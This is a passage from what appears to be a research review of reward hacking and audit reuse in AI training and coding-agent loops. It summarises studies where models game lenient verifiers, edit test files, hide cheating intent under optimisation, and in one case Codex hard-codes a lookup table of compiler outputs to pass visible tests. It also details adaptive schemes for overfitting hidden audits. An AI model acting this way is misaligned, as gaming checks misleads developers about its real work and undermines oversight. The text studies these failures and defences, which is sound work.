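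The false acceptance rate was the same in all these conditions, so it cannot predict which errors will spread. It also cannot predict which repairs to a verifier will help most. Li and colleagues compared two patches that removed equal numbers of accepted errors. Removing the wrong answer that all prompts shared left the model 8 points more accurate than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points more accurate at the higher learning rate. The network is tiny and the researchers planted the errors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

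### Language models trained on checks they can game

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open language model, in two runs that differed only in the verifier. In each task, the model reads descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The lenient verifier checks only whether the output gives every listed train the right label, so a model can pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one. The stricter verifier renames the trains and cars before checking, so a list of names fails while a real rule still works.

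Both verifiers scored both runs, with a maximum reward of 10. In the run that used the lenient verifier as its reward, the two scores stayed close together until about step 250. The lenient score then kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and after 500 steps the gap was about 3.5 points. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero, which rules out only the shortcuts that renaming would expose.

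The two scores agreed early in the first run, so accepted errors must have been rare then, and self-reinforcement could have done little to start their spread. Under Moya and colleagues' account, either leakage was positive or the model found the shortcut through random sampling, which gradient flow leaves out.

Released models also used the shortcut more under heavier optimisation. Olmo 3 32B used it on none of 1,000 tasks, whereas Olmo 3.1 32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer, used it on 13. More search at answering time had a similar effect. GPT-5 mini used the shortcut on none of the tasks at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

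Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, examined how much the errors a model learns before reinforcement learning affect the outcome. Their models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but could also edit the file that tests the answer or change the problem. The training reward depended on passing the test, while a separate true reward, not used in training, checked the expression against the original problem.

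Two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly with reinforcement learning. The next experiment began with fine-tuning on the 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the tests, about 1.2% of which had passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but after this fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning it cheated on 96% of problems. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated.

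Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Cheating appeared sooner in training when the data contained more cheats. Llama 3.2 3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% with all three shares, while the two Qwen models levelled off at a lower rate with 5% cheats than with 10% or 20%. As in the bandit runs, the starting share mattered, but Llama 3.1 8B's resistance shows that this share alone does not predict the result.

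### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot be sure of detecting accepted errors from the training record alone, even if that record contains every prompt, response, verdict, parameter and gradient, and anything the developer could compute from them.

The proof compares a situation in which every response the verifier accepts is correct with one in which some are wrong. The starting model, verifier and training procedure are the same in both, and none of them has access to the true labels. If the random choices are also the same, the first prompt, response and verdict will match, and so will the first update. The two models are then still identical, so the second step and every later one also match, and the two records are the same at the end.

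If the record is identical with and without errors, a monitor that reads only the record must raise an alarm equally often in both situations. Its rates of missed errors and false alarms then add up to at least 1, which is the extreme case of the bound that Guo and colleagues derived for gates.

Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not help a monitor identify which ones. Suppose the verifier accepts answers X and Y, exactly one of which is correct. The record is the same whichever it is, so any conclusion the monitor draws about X is wrong in one of the two cases. In at least one case, its chance of error is one half or more.

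The same swap shows that the record alone isn't enough to correct training. A correction that makes Y rarer without making X rarer helps if Y is the error, but if X is the error, it reduces correct responses without reducing errors. A KL penalty uses no information about which answers are correct, so it can't guarantee fewer errors without also reducing correct responses.

### What the proof leaves open

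These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling of the accepted responses. Some of those labellings are absurd, such as one in which a list of train names counts as a proper rule and the statement about red cars does not. Anyone who understands the task can dismiss such labellings, and the proof may not apply to the ones that remain.

Helff and colleagues' renaming test relies on this kind of knowledge. It uses the fact that a general rule does not depend on what the trains are called, so it needs no answer key. In Countdown-Code, an honest solution never has to change the tests or the problem, so comparing the files before and after is enough to detect cheating.

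Readable reasoning can help in the same way, but less dependably. A model may write that it intends to hard-code an answer, but this is evidence of an error only to a reader who knows what the task requires and believes the model's stated plan is its real one. Training can also weaken this evidence. Khalifa and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which a model first cheated openly and then, under stronger optimisation, kept cheating while hiding its intent.

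A monitor can work well on a particular task, but its reliability depends on assumptions from outside the record. More verdicts from the same verifier cannot test them.

### Turning audit labels into a correction

Each audit label eliminates every labelling that disagrees with it. Moya and colleagues use the labels to correct the training update.

The algorithm first estimates ∇E, the direction in which the probability of accepted errors, E = pq, rises fastest. Moving the opposite way makes accepted errors rarer, but it can also make correct responses rarer, because both depend on the same parameters. In one set of bandit runs, this raw correction initially made both rarer.

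To prevent this, the algorithm removes the part of ∇E that lies along the reward gradient g. The remainder, P∇E, is at right angles to g, so moving along it does not alter how fast acceptance is rising at that moment. Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so whatever probability the correction takes from errors goes to correct responses. The full update is

g − λ·P∇E,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Accepted errors become rarer if

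λ·|P∇E|² > ∇E·g,

which means that the correction must outweigh the push that the verifier's reward gives to errors. If ∇E points exactly along g, nothing remains after the projection and no value of λ helps.

Moya and colleagues also bound the error share over a whole run. If D is the largest upward pressure on the log odds and κ measures how effective the correction remains, then after time t

q(t) ≤ q(0)·exp(−λκt) + [D/(4λκ)]·[1 − exp(−λκt)].

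The effect of the starting error share fades, leaving an error share of at most D/(4λκ). With D = 1 and λκ = 5, the error share can't settle above 5%. The bound fails if training moves the model to a point where the labels no longer give a useful direction.

The theorem assumes that the audit covers every accepted error the model might produce during the run. A partial audit also works if the errors it finds give roughly the same direction as all the errors would. A random sample does this on average. If each accepted response has a one-in-four chance of being audited, the algorithm can count each error it finds four times to get an unbiased, though noisier, estimate of ∇E. There is no guarantee for any kind of error that the audit can never examine. In bandit runs with fixed audit sets, the final probability of the errors stayed high when the audit covered only a small fraction of them.

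### The language-model test

Moya and colleagues then tried the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. A response was correct only if every digit was right, but the verifier checked just the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint produced an accepted error. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected responses, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with and without the correction.

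| Training | Correct responses on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| Correction, with all accepted responses audited | 97.2% |
| Correction, with a random quarter audited | 95.2% |

With GRPO alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the test responses, and almost all the accepted responses were wrong. A developer who could audit every accepted response would have a perfect verifier and could reward correct answers. The result with a quarter of the labels is therefore more useful, since correctness was only 2 points lower than with all of them.

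The test conditions favoured sparse auditing. The prompts offered one obvious way to cheat, and random selection ensured that audits kept finding it. A coding agent can produce many kinds of accepted error, some too rare for a small sample to catch. The audit labels were also perfect. If an audit wrongly marked correct responses as errors, the correction would train the model to avoid those correct responses.

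The assumption that the verifier never rejects correct work also matters. If it rejects some correct responses, they fall outside the accepted group and the correction doesn't protect them. Total correctness can then fall even while accepted errors become rarer. Making a verifier stricter to keep errors out makes this problem more likely.

Correctness information can take less work to use before reinforcement learning starts than during it. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions from the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated during reinforcement learning, and its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of the methods they tried. The filter needed only one check of a fixed dataset. It would not have helped the two models that learned to cheat without any examples.

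When cheating appeared during training, reducing the reward whenever it was detected kept cheating below 20% while the true reward continued to improve. A strict instruction not to modify the tests also reduced cheating, but the true reward fell to zero, which a count of accepted errors alone would not have shown.

Examples of good work can also provide information about correctness. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained a model in the Countdown-Code environment with a reward learned partly from demonstrations, 10% of which showed cheating. The model rarely cheated and nearly matched one trained directly on the true reward, but the method depends on most demonstrations being honest.

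## How a hidden audit set loses its value through reuse

Whenever a loop uses an audit's results as training labels or to choose between candidates, its later candidates come to depend on the particular items in the audit. The audit score can then overstate true quality, as the verifier's score does.

Choosing the candidate with the highest audit score can be enough to make that score misleading. Suppose a loop produces 1,000 candidates that answer yes-or-no questions at random, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. An audit of 1,000 questions measures each candidate's accuracy with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 such measurements is, on average, 3.2 standard errors above the mean, so the top candidate will score about 55% on the audit but about 50% on new questions.

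The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of a million would score about 58%. A larger audit reduces the overstatement, and with 10,000 questions the best of 1,000 candidates would score only 51.6%. For candidates fixed in advance, the overstatement is roughly proportional to √((log n)/N), where n is the number of candidates and N is the number of audit questions.

### When each answer shapes the next candidate

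A loop can do much more damage if it uses audit results to build new candidates. Suppose it submits the same random guessers one at a time and learns only whether each scored above 50%. It then builds a final candidate that answers each question by a majority vote of the guessers, reversing the votes of those that did not score above 50%.

Each guesser's vote is right slightly more often than chance on the 1,000 audit questions, and the voting adds up those small advantages. The final candidate scores about 60% on the audit after 100 submissions and about 79% after 1,000, compared with 55% for keeping only the best guesser. The final candidate's accuracy on new questions is still 50%.

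### Counting the possible answers

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent measurements can stray from the truth. For a candidate chosen before anyone draws the N audit items, and for scores between 0 and 1,

P(measured score − true score > r) ≤ exp(−2Nr²).

For M candidates fixed in advance, the chance that the audit overstates at least one candidate's score by more than r is at most M times the largest such chance for any single candidate.

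An adaptive loop does not fix its candidates in advance, but the set of candidates it could ever submit is fixed. Imagine running the loop before the audit items exist, once for every possible sequence of yes-or-no answers. Each sequence leads to a definite candidate. With k answers there are 2ᵏ full sequences, and including the candidates submitted along the way gives fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹. Whatever the real audit answers, the loop's candidates come from this list. With probability at least 1 − β, the overstatement is therefore at most

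r = √{[(k + 1)·log 2 + log(1/β)]/(2N)}.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, states the bound in this form and notes that the argument is standard. With 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the margin is 7 points after ten bits of feedback, 19 after a hundred and 59 after a thousand. The voting trick gains 10 points from a hundred bits and 29 from a thousand, about half the margin in each case.

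The count covers every answer the audit could have given, so the bound holds whatever strategy the loop uses. A pass count out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so returning it uses up the audit about ten times as fast as returning a one-bit verdict. Gallego calculates that, to keep the margin within a tenth of the score range, a ten-round loop needs about 530 items if each round returns one bit and about 67,000 if each round returns three 64-bit numbers.

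The bound assumes that the loop has no other information about the audit items, so it does not apply if a language model saw them in training.

### Candidates that recognise the test items

Gallego also proves that the √(k/N) rate cannot be improved in general, by constructing an attack that achieves it. The attack requires candidates that can detect each item's type. Suppose there are m equally common types, and a candidate can be built to score σ above or below a baseline on any of them.

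The attack groups the types into pairs. For each pair, A and B, it submits a candidate that does better than the baseline on A and worse on B, and the audit returns whether the candidate beats the baseline overall. Since A and B are equally common in the long run, the result shows only which type happens to appear more often in this audit. The final candidate does better than the baseline on the more frequent type in each pair and worse on the other.

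Its true score is the same as the baseline's, because each gain cancels a loss. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of items of each type in the audit, its measured score is higher by

(σ/N) · (sum over pairs of |n_A − n_B|),

which averages at least (σ/8)·√(m/N), provided m is no more than N/4. The attack uses m/2 bits, so the overstatement grows as √(k/N), like the upper bound. With 1,000 items, 200 types and σ at 50 points, it takes 100 bits and gains at least 2.8 points on average. Gallego's simulations suggest a typical gain of about 12.5 points, against the upper limit of 19.

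The assumption is realistic for programs, because they can branch on their inputs. When Gallego used language models to optimise GPU code, the models wrote such branches without being told to cheat.

Drawing audit items from a very large set of possible values weakens the attack. If no value has a probability above μ and a candidate can single out at most L values, the average overstatement on an audit of N items is at most 2σL√(μ/N). For example, if an audit has 2,048 items drawn from 100,000 equally likely values, a program that singles out 128 values can gain at most 1.8% of σ. If only 128 values were possible, the attack would gain at least 3.1% of σ, and it gained about 14% in simulations.

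This protection fails if a program sorts items into ranges, such as small, medium and large inputs, because the ranges combine many rare values into a few common types. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, grouping them made the attack more than 40 times as effective.

### The Ladder

Machine learning competitions faced this problem before automated agents did. Contestants submit predictions repeatedly, see their scores on a public leaderboard and adjust their models. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that reveals much less. For each submission, it does the following:

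1. It scores the submission on the hidden items.
2. If the score beats the best published score by more than a fixed step η, it publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, it publishes the previous best score again.

With η at 0.05, the published score can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions arrive. A full record of the feedback needs to list only the rounds in which the score rose and the new values. For k submissions, that takes roughly (1/η)·log(k/η) bits instead of at least k. Putting this into the counting argument gives an error of about

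η + √[log k/(ηN)].

A smaller step makes the published score more precise but allows more improvements and so reveals more about the hidden set. These two effects balance when η is about (log k/N)^(1/3), and the error is then of the same order. By contrast, Blum and Hardt note that when a leaderboard publishes every score, the error can grow as √k.

The Ladder's advantage appears mainly when there are very many submissions. With 10,000 items and η at 0.05, its theorem gives a margin of about 16 points after 1,000 submissions and 19 after a million. Unrestricted yes-or-no answers give a margin of 19 points after 1,000 submissions and no useful guarantee after a million.

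The guarantee covers only the best score so far, and a contestant who fails to improve on it does not learn how close the attempt came. Blum and Hardt chose this limited goal because earlier work had shown that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can accurately score many more than N² adaptively chosen submissions.

The Ladder paper also tests a version of its leaderboard that sets the step automatically. Under a deliberate attack, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's scores were only slightly biased. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly, but those contestants had overfitted little.

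Contestants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same applies to agents that share their results, if each has its own Ladder on the same items. Giving them one shared Ladder avoids this growth, because everyone who submits to it counts as a single contestant in the proof.

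### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues, who wrote *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a different mechanism. Their reusable holdout compares a candidate's score on the training data, which the loop can see, with its score on the hidden data:

1. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, the mechanism returns the training score.
2. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
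3. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The mechanism also adds noise to the comparison in the first step. Suppose the threshold is 4 points and a candidate scores 90% on the training data. If it scores 89% on the hidden data, the mechanism will usually return 90%, which reveals only that the two scores roughly agree. If it scores 70%, the mechanism returns a figure near 70% and the budget falls by one. The noise limits how much any one hidden item can affect the answers, so the answers reveal little about particular items. A loop that rarely overfits can therefore query the hidden set a great many times.

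The method works best when both sets of items come from the same source. SpecBench's two suites differ by design, so a program that doesn't game the tests can still score much lower on the hidden suite than on the visible one. Each such result would use up some of the budget even though the loop had not overfitted to the hidden tests.

### Why reused benchmarks have held up

Researchers have reused some benchmarks for years with much less damage than the worst case allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews the evidence. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used sets of labelled images, using the original procedures. Models were noticeably less accurate on the new images, but improvements on the old tests largely carried over, so overfitting to the old tests was probably not the main cause of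 the drop. Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Reuse sometimes does little harm, possibly because competing models often make the same predictions, so a thousand submissions may contain far fewer than a thousand distinct candidates. It may also help that a test set is harder to exploit by guessing when the task has many possible answers. However, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found that automated tuning of model settings commonly overfits its validation data. The effect was usually mild, but the chosen settings sometimes did worse on new data than the defaults.

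Bertran and colleagues propose that reuse does little harm because successful machine learning strategies have short descriptions. A researcher may see thousands of scores, but the winning method often consists of a few familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a batch size. If a few words can convey the method to another expert, the method can contain only a little information about the test items.

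### Passing a strategy on in 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues tested this with agents based on Claude Opus. They used eight datasets: census records, synthetic gene-expression data, film-review sentences, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, images for training a diffusion model, human preference comparisons for a reward model, and Wikipedia text for a language model. An explorer agent repeatedly edited a training script, trained a model and received the model's score on a validation set. The software prevented the agent from accessing the validation examples, and a separate holdout set measured true performance.

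Whenever the explorer improved its best score, another agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fresh agent received the summary and the training data, but not the validation set or the explorer's code and records. It came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, on 38 of 41 checkpoints. The three failures involved ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With 64-token summaries, the total was also 38. Agents with no summary did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries conveyed useful information.

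Under the 5% tolerance, a model with 94% accuracy could lose 4.7 points and still count as reproduced, so the test might miss modest overfitting. The holdout results are more direct evidence, and they stayed close to the validation results on all eight datasets.

In the second experiment, the explorer received only one bit of feedback after each submission, which showed whether the new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight datasets, these explorers matched or slightly exceeded the holdout performance of explorers that saw numerical scores. Apparently, the scores taught the explorers little beyond whether a change had helped.

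Each run allowed at most 50 submissions and seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the number of possible feedback records at the j-th improvement is the number of ways to place the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining 49 submissions. The margins below are for 5,000 validation items and 95% confidence across all seven checkpoints.

| Improvement | Possible feedback records | Margin (points) |
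|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 6 | about 1.9 million | 4.5 |
| 7 | about 14 million | 4.7 |

Seven improvements roughly double the margin. The fourteen million possible records correspond to about 24 bits, fewer than one per answer, because most of the 50 answers report no improvement. The margins hold only if the researchers fix both limits before the run. A sharper version of Hoeffding's inequality narrowed the margins on the five classification datasets to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The differences between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0 to 1.9 points, all within the margins.

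In the final experiment, Bertran and colleagues tried to make the explorer agents overfit by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximise validation performance by any means. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The explorers trained directly on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries failed to reproduce the validation result at all 38 of these checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. Failing to reproduce a result is therefore a good sign of blatant overfitting. The experiment does not show whether the same test would detect the subtler overfitting that builds up through repeated scoring.

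### When short descriptions stop protecting

A short description limits overfitting but does not rule it out. A summary could include the best-scoring of 1,000 random seeds, which takes only about 10 bits to specify. For the random guessers at the start of this section, choosing that seed raises the score by 5 points. A 32-token summary can hold far more information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the counting argument gives a margin of about 20 points for 5,000 items and 6 points for 50,000. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, because it treats every string of 32 tokens as equally likely, whereas real summaries use a much smaller set of familiar terms.

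How short a description must be depends on the size of the audit. An amount of information that hardly matters in an audit of 50,000 images can be enough to defeat an audit of three test cases. One line of code can check for a particular input size and switch to code tuned for it, and a 32-token summary could easily convey this trick. The short-description argument is therefore weakest for coding agents, because their programs can detect particular inputs and their audits often have few distinct cases.

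Agents that write arbitrary code can produce very long solutions, such as a table of remembered answers. To fill the table, they need information about the items, which they could get from detailed test reports, access to the test files or their training data. If a one-bit verdict is the only feedback, the program's length does not matter, because the counting argument depends on the number of possible feedback records.

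### Wrong steps within a real gain

An audit may measure a loop's total gain well and still approve many changes that do not help. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran loops in which a small language model proposed changes to a program that predicts forest types from map data. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round, and used the same 2,000 evaluation items throughout. They measured true performance on a separate set of 50,000 items.

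The simplest rule was to adopt the proposal with the largest measured gain in each round. Over 30 runs, this led to about 390 adopted changes, of which 75 (19%) brought no true improvement. The final systems still gained 7.04 points in true accuracy, and the gain measured on the reused items was only 0.43 points too high. With 10,000 items, that error fell to 0.15 points, but 71 adopted changes still brought no improvement. Reuse therefore did little harm here for developers who want only a better final system, but those who want to know which changes helped would be wrong about one adopted change in six, even with the larger set.

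Sun and colleagues propose a stricter gate, REUSE. It returns to the loop only which proposal it has adopted, if any, and uses the counting argument to set a standard of evidence. If p changes have been adopted before round t, with K proposals per round, the number of possible histories is the number of ways to choose p of the t − 1 earlier rounds, times Kᵖ. REUSE divides its permitted error rate among all the comparisons these histories could produce, so it requires stronger evidence as the run goes on.

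With 2,000 items, REUSE adopted about three changes per run, none of them false, and gained 7.02 points. A standard correction that divided the error rate equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons also adopted no false changes, but gained only 2.35 points. The size of this difference is puzzling because, late in a run, REUSE requires much stronger evidence than the standard correction. Its candidates may have been better before they reached the gate, since the method lets a loop first choose its best proposal on separate development data. The experiment covers only one classification task, and larger coding agents might behave differently.

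### Submission budgets

Developers can use the counting argument to calculate how often they can use an audit. If the margin must stay within 10 points at 95% confidence, an audit of 1,000 items can give 23 yes-or-no verdicts or two full pass counts, and an audit of 10,000 items can give 283 verdicts. These are worst-case limits, and Bertran and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary loops can often exceed them without much harm.

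Current benchmarks vary widely in how much feedback they allow. *WildRoadBench* (2026), in which agents look for road damage in aerial photographs, limits the number of submissions and returns one score for each, with no details about individual images. The test software in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tells agents to run the official scorer "early and often". The score includes hidden datasets, so those datasets are part of the verifier.

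In *AUTOMARK* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026), agents designed watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals that identify text as machine-generated. The first agent in each run could submit four designs to a private evaluation, and each later agent could submit one. The researchers set this budget because they found that it led to more creative designs and less fine-tuning of settings. It did not cap the total use of the evaluation, because each new agent got a new submission and could read all the earlier results. The private evaluation scored 52 designs over four runs.

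### Post-search holdouts

A safer check is to score the final candidate once, after the search has ended, on data the search never used. Gloaguen and colleagues retested two designs that their agents had produced, using new prompts in English and Chinese, an additional language model and a different model to paraphrase the watermarked text. The designs' advantages largely carried over. For example, on paraphrased English text from Llama 3.1 8B, the stronger version of one design detected 82% of watermarked passages, compared with 71% for the best earlier method.

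*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) reports more mixed results. Across three runs and 661 experiments, AI agents searched for better ways to combine professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth. Their score covered 65 forecast dates up to the end of 2016. Shin added the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the search had finished.

| Run | Error compared with a simple average, during the search | On later data |
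|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% lower | 5.5% lower |
| 2 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

All three methods did better during the search than afterwards, and the third did worse than averaging the forecasts. Overfitting may not explain all of the decline, because the economy also changed, most obviously during the pandemic. The later data cover only 36 quarters, and neither of the two remaining improvements was statistically significant. Shin also warns that a language model may have learned about the later period during training, even though the data were not in its working files.

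If a developer uses a post-search holdout to pick the best of three runs, the winner's score is again somewhat too high, though picking from three inflates it far less than picking from hundreds.

### Fresh items

New audit items restore independence, because no existing candidate could have adapted to them. They are often expensive, so developers may consider splitting a large audit into batches and using each only once, but reusing the whole audit sometimes gives a smaller margin of error. Suppose a loop needs ten verdicts and has 10,000 items. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 5.1 points with a new batch of 1,000 items for each verdict, and about 2.3 points if all 10,000 are used every time and the audit returns only a verdict.

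Single-use batches become the better option when feedback is detailed. If each answer reveals ten bits, reusing all 10,000 items gives a margin of about 6 points, while single-use batches still give 5.1, because information about an old batch does not help with a new one. Developers therefore have more reason to use fresh items if they return full scores or error reports, and can reuse a large set for longer if they return only a verdict.

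Fresh items must also be hard to predict. If they come from a short public list, such as a few standard input sizes, a program can include special handling for every entry in advance. Changing the kind of item can prevent this, but it makes scores harder to compare over time because a new set may be harder than the last. Developers should therefore score both the starting system and the latest system on each new set.

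## Hidden tests in automated coding and research loops

If an audit's results never reach the loop, researchers can use it to score candidates at every stage of a search without the search overfitting to it. Several groups have used hidden tests this way to study what happens as coding agents search for longer.

### Visible and hidden scores on SpecBench

Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 searches on SpecBench, the 30 programming tasks with separate visible and hidden test suites. They used OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode, which works with models from many developers. Besides the Autoresearch and Linear strategies, they tested AIDE, which builds a tree of candidate programs and repeatedly picks the most promising one to extend or repair.

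Most combinations of agent and strategy scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points with every strategy. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, and OpenCode with AIDE. Linear also left large gaps, although it does not use visible scores to choose between candidates.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps. The models' visible scores were nearly the same, so a developer who compared only those would have missed this. But Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, so a strong model does not guarantee a small gap.

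The gap also grew with task size, which Zhao and colleagues measured by the number of lines in the reference program. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. That adds up to about 50 points between the smallest task, a 1,500-line JSON parser, and the largest, a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

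The fit is weak (R² = 0.21), so size is a poor predictor for any particular task. Size may not be the cause either, because the larger tasks also had thinner visible tests.

| Lines in reference program | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 5 |
| Over 25,000 | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1 |

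The visible test suites stayed about the same length while the programs grew ninefold, so the larger tasks had less visible testing per line of code. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a more lenient verifier from the effect of program size.

More search did not close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started fairly small and grew later in the search. The 90th percentile of the gap stayed high throughout and often rose. The typical gap changed less with Autoresearch. These curves track only the gap, so they do not show whether the average search reached the point of overoptimisation.

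### Gaming or inability

Some of the gap comes from cheating. In one search on the C compiler task, Codex wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its new "compiler" recognised each test program and produced the stored answer. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it for its higher visible score.

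When Zhao and colleagues inspected a selection of programs, they found few exploits like this. More often, the agent had built each feature separately. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues do not think the agent did this deliberately.

The hidden tests are harder than the visible ones, although they add no new requirements. A programmer who had never seen the visible tests might still do worse on the hidden suite, which would give a positive gap without any optimisation. Weaker models have larger gaps, which fits this explanation, since combining features takes more skill than building them one at a time.

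Zhao and colleagues ran another experiment that helps to separate gaming from inability, in which they added tests of combined features to the visible suite. The extra tests should close the gap if the agent can combine features but has had no feedback that rewards it, and should make little difference if it lacks the ability. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that hidden suite has only 11 tests, so the change amounts to about three tests. On several other tasks the gap barely moved, and on the C compiler task it grew by 25 points. Missing feedback therefore seems to explain some of the gaps and missing ability others, and a stricter verifier helped only where the agent was able to meet its requirements.

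A gap can also come from a hole in the tests that guided development. Zhao and colleagues ran the SpecBench suites on Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, with a different collection of tests as its target. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible SpecBench tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones. Nearly all of its 50 or so failures were among the 61 tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, which the original collection did not cover. A compiler that handled every valid program perfectly and never rejected an invalid one would have a gap of about 20 points on this task. (About half of the hidden tests came from the collection that had guided the compiler's development, so its hidden score is not fully independent.)

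Judging quality from the gap between visible and hidden test scores also requires the hidden score itself, because a program that fails every test has no gap. The change in the gap over a search is more informative than its final size, because an early gap may reflect only that the hidden tests are harder.

### From 10 steps to 100

The same team at Weco AI, the company that developed AIDE, had already studied the effect of search length in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*. The agents used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex or Claude Opus 4.5 and optimised code for 100 steps. On 43 KernelBench tasks, they tried to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. They could see how fast a kernel ran on its own, while the hidden measure was the speed of training a whole model with the kernel inserted. On 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, a collection of contest problems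 in scheduling, packing and similar areas, the agents saw scores on some of the test cases, and the hidden measure was the score on the full set.

The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the visible measure improved on the starting code and the hidden measure did not. This happened in 73.8% of the KernelBench results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results. On KernelBench, the share with only a visible gain rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. (The study does not explain why the figure at 100 steps is lower than the overall 73.8%. In places it describes the two percentages as the difference between the share of tasks with visible gains and the share with hidden gains.)

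The rise could occur even if later steps were no more deceptive, because a search can count as reward hacking only after it has improved the visible measure, and longer searches are more likely to have done so. If three quarters of visible gains were empty at every stage, the share of tasks with an empty gain would still rise from 26.4% to 57.8% as the share with any visible gain rose from about 35% to 77%. The result shows that empty gains accumulate as a search goes on, but not that hidden performance falls.

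Some of the empty gains may also have been real improvements that were too small to detect. If a kernel takes 2% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, and measurement noise could easily hide that. Such an optimisation would not be gaming, though it would still be wasted effort for a developer who cares about training speed.

The researchers also had the agents review their own search history for signs of reward hacking. On KernelBench, the reward hacking rate was 78.5% without reviews and 61.5% when each step had a 15% chance of triggering one. With a chance of 10% or 20%, the rate was about 80%. There is no obvious reason for only the middle setting to work, so part of the benefit may be luck. Reviewing after every visible improvement lowered the rate to 59.1% on KernelBench but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

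### Kernels tuned to the settings that the loop measured

Gallego ran comparable loops on 22 kernel-writing tasks from scientific computing and cryptography, and investigated the cause of every failure. In each round, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 revised the current best kernel and received the revision's speed and accuracy at three settings, such as three problem sizes. The loop kept the revision if it was correct at all three and faster on average. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the final kernel once at a hidden setting. The instructions required kernels to work at any setting.

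Of the 65 searches, 53 produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting one at the visible settings. In 16 of those 53 cases (30%), the kernel was less than 5% faster at the hidden setting or gave wrong answers. Treating the cases as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 44%.

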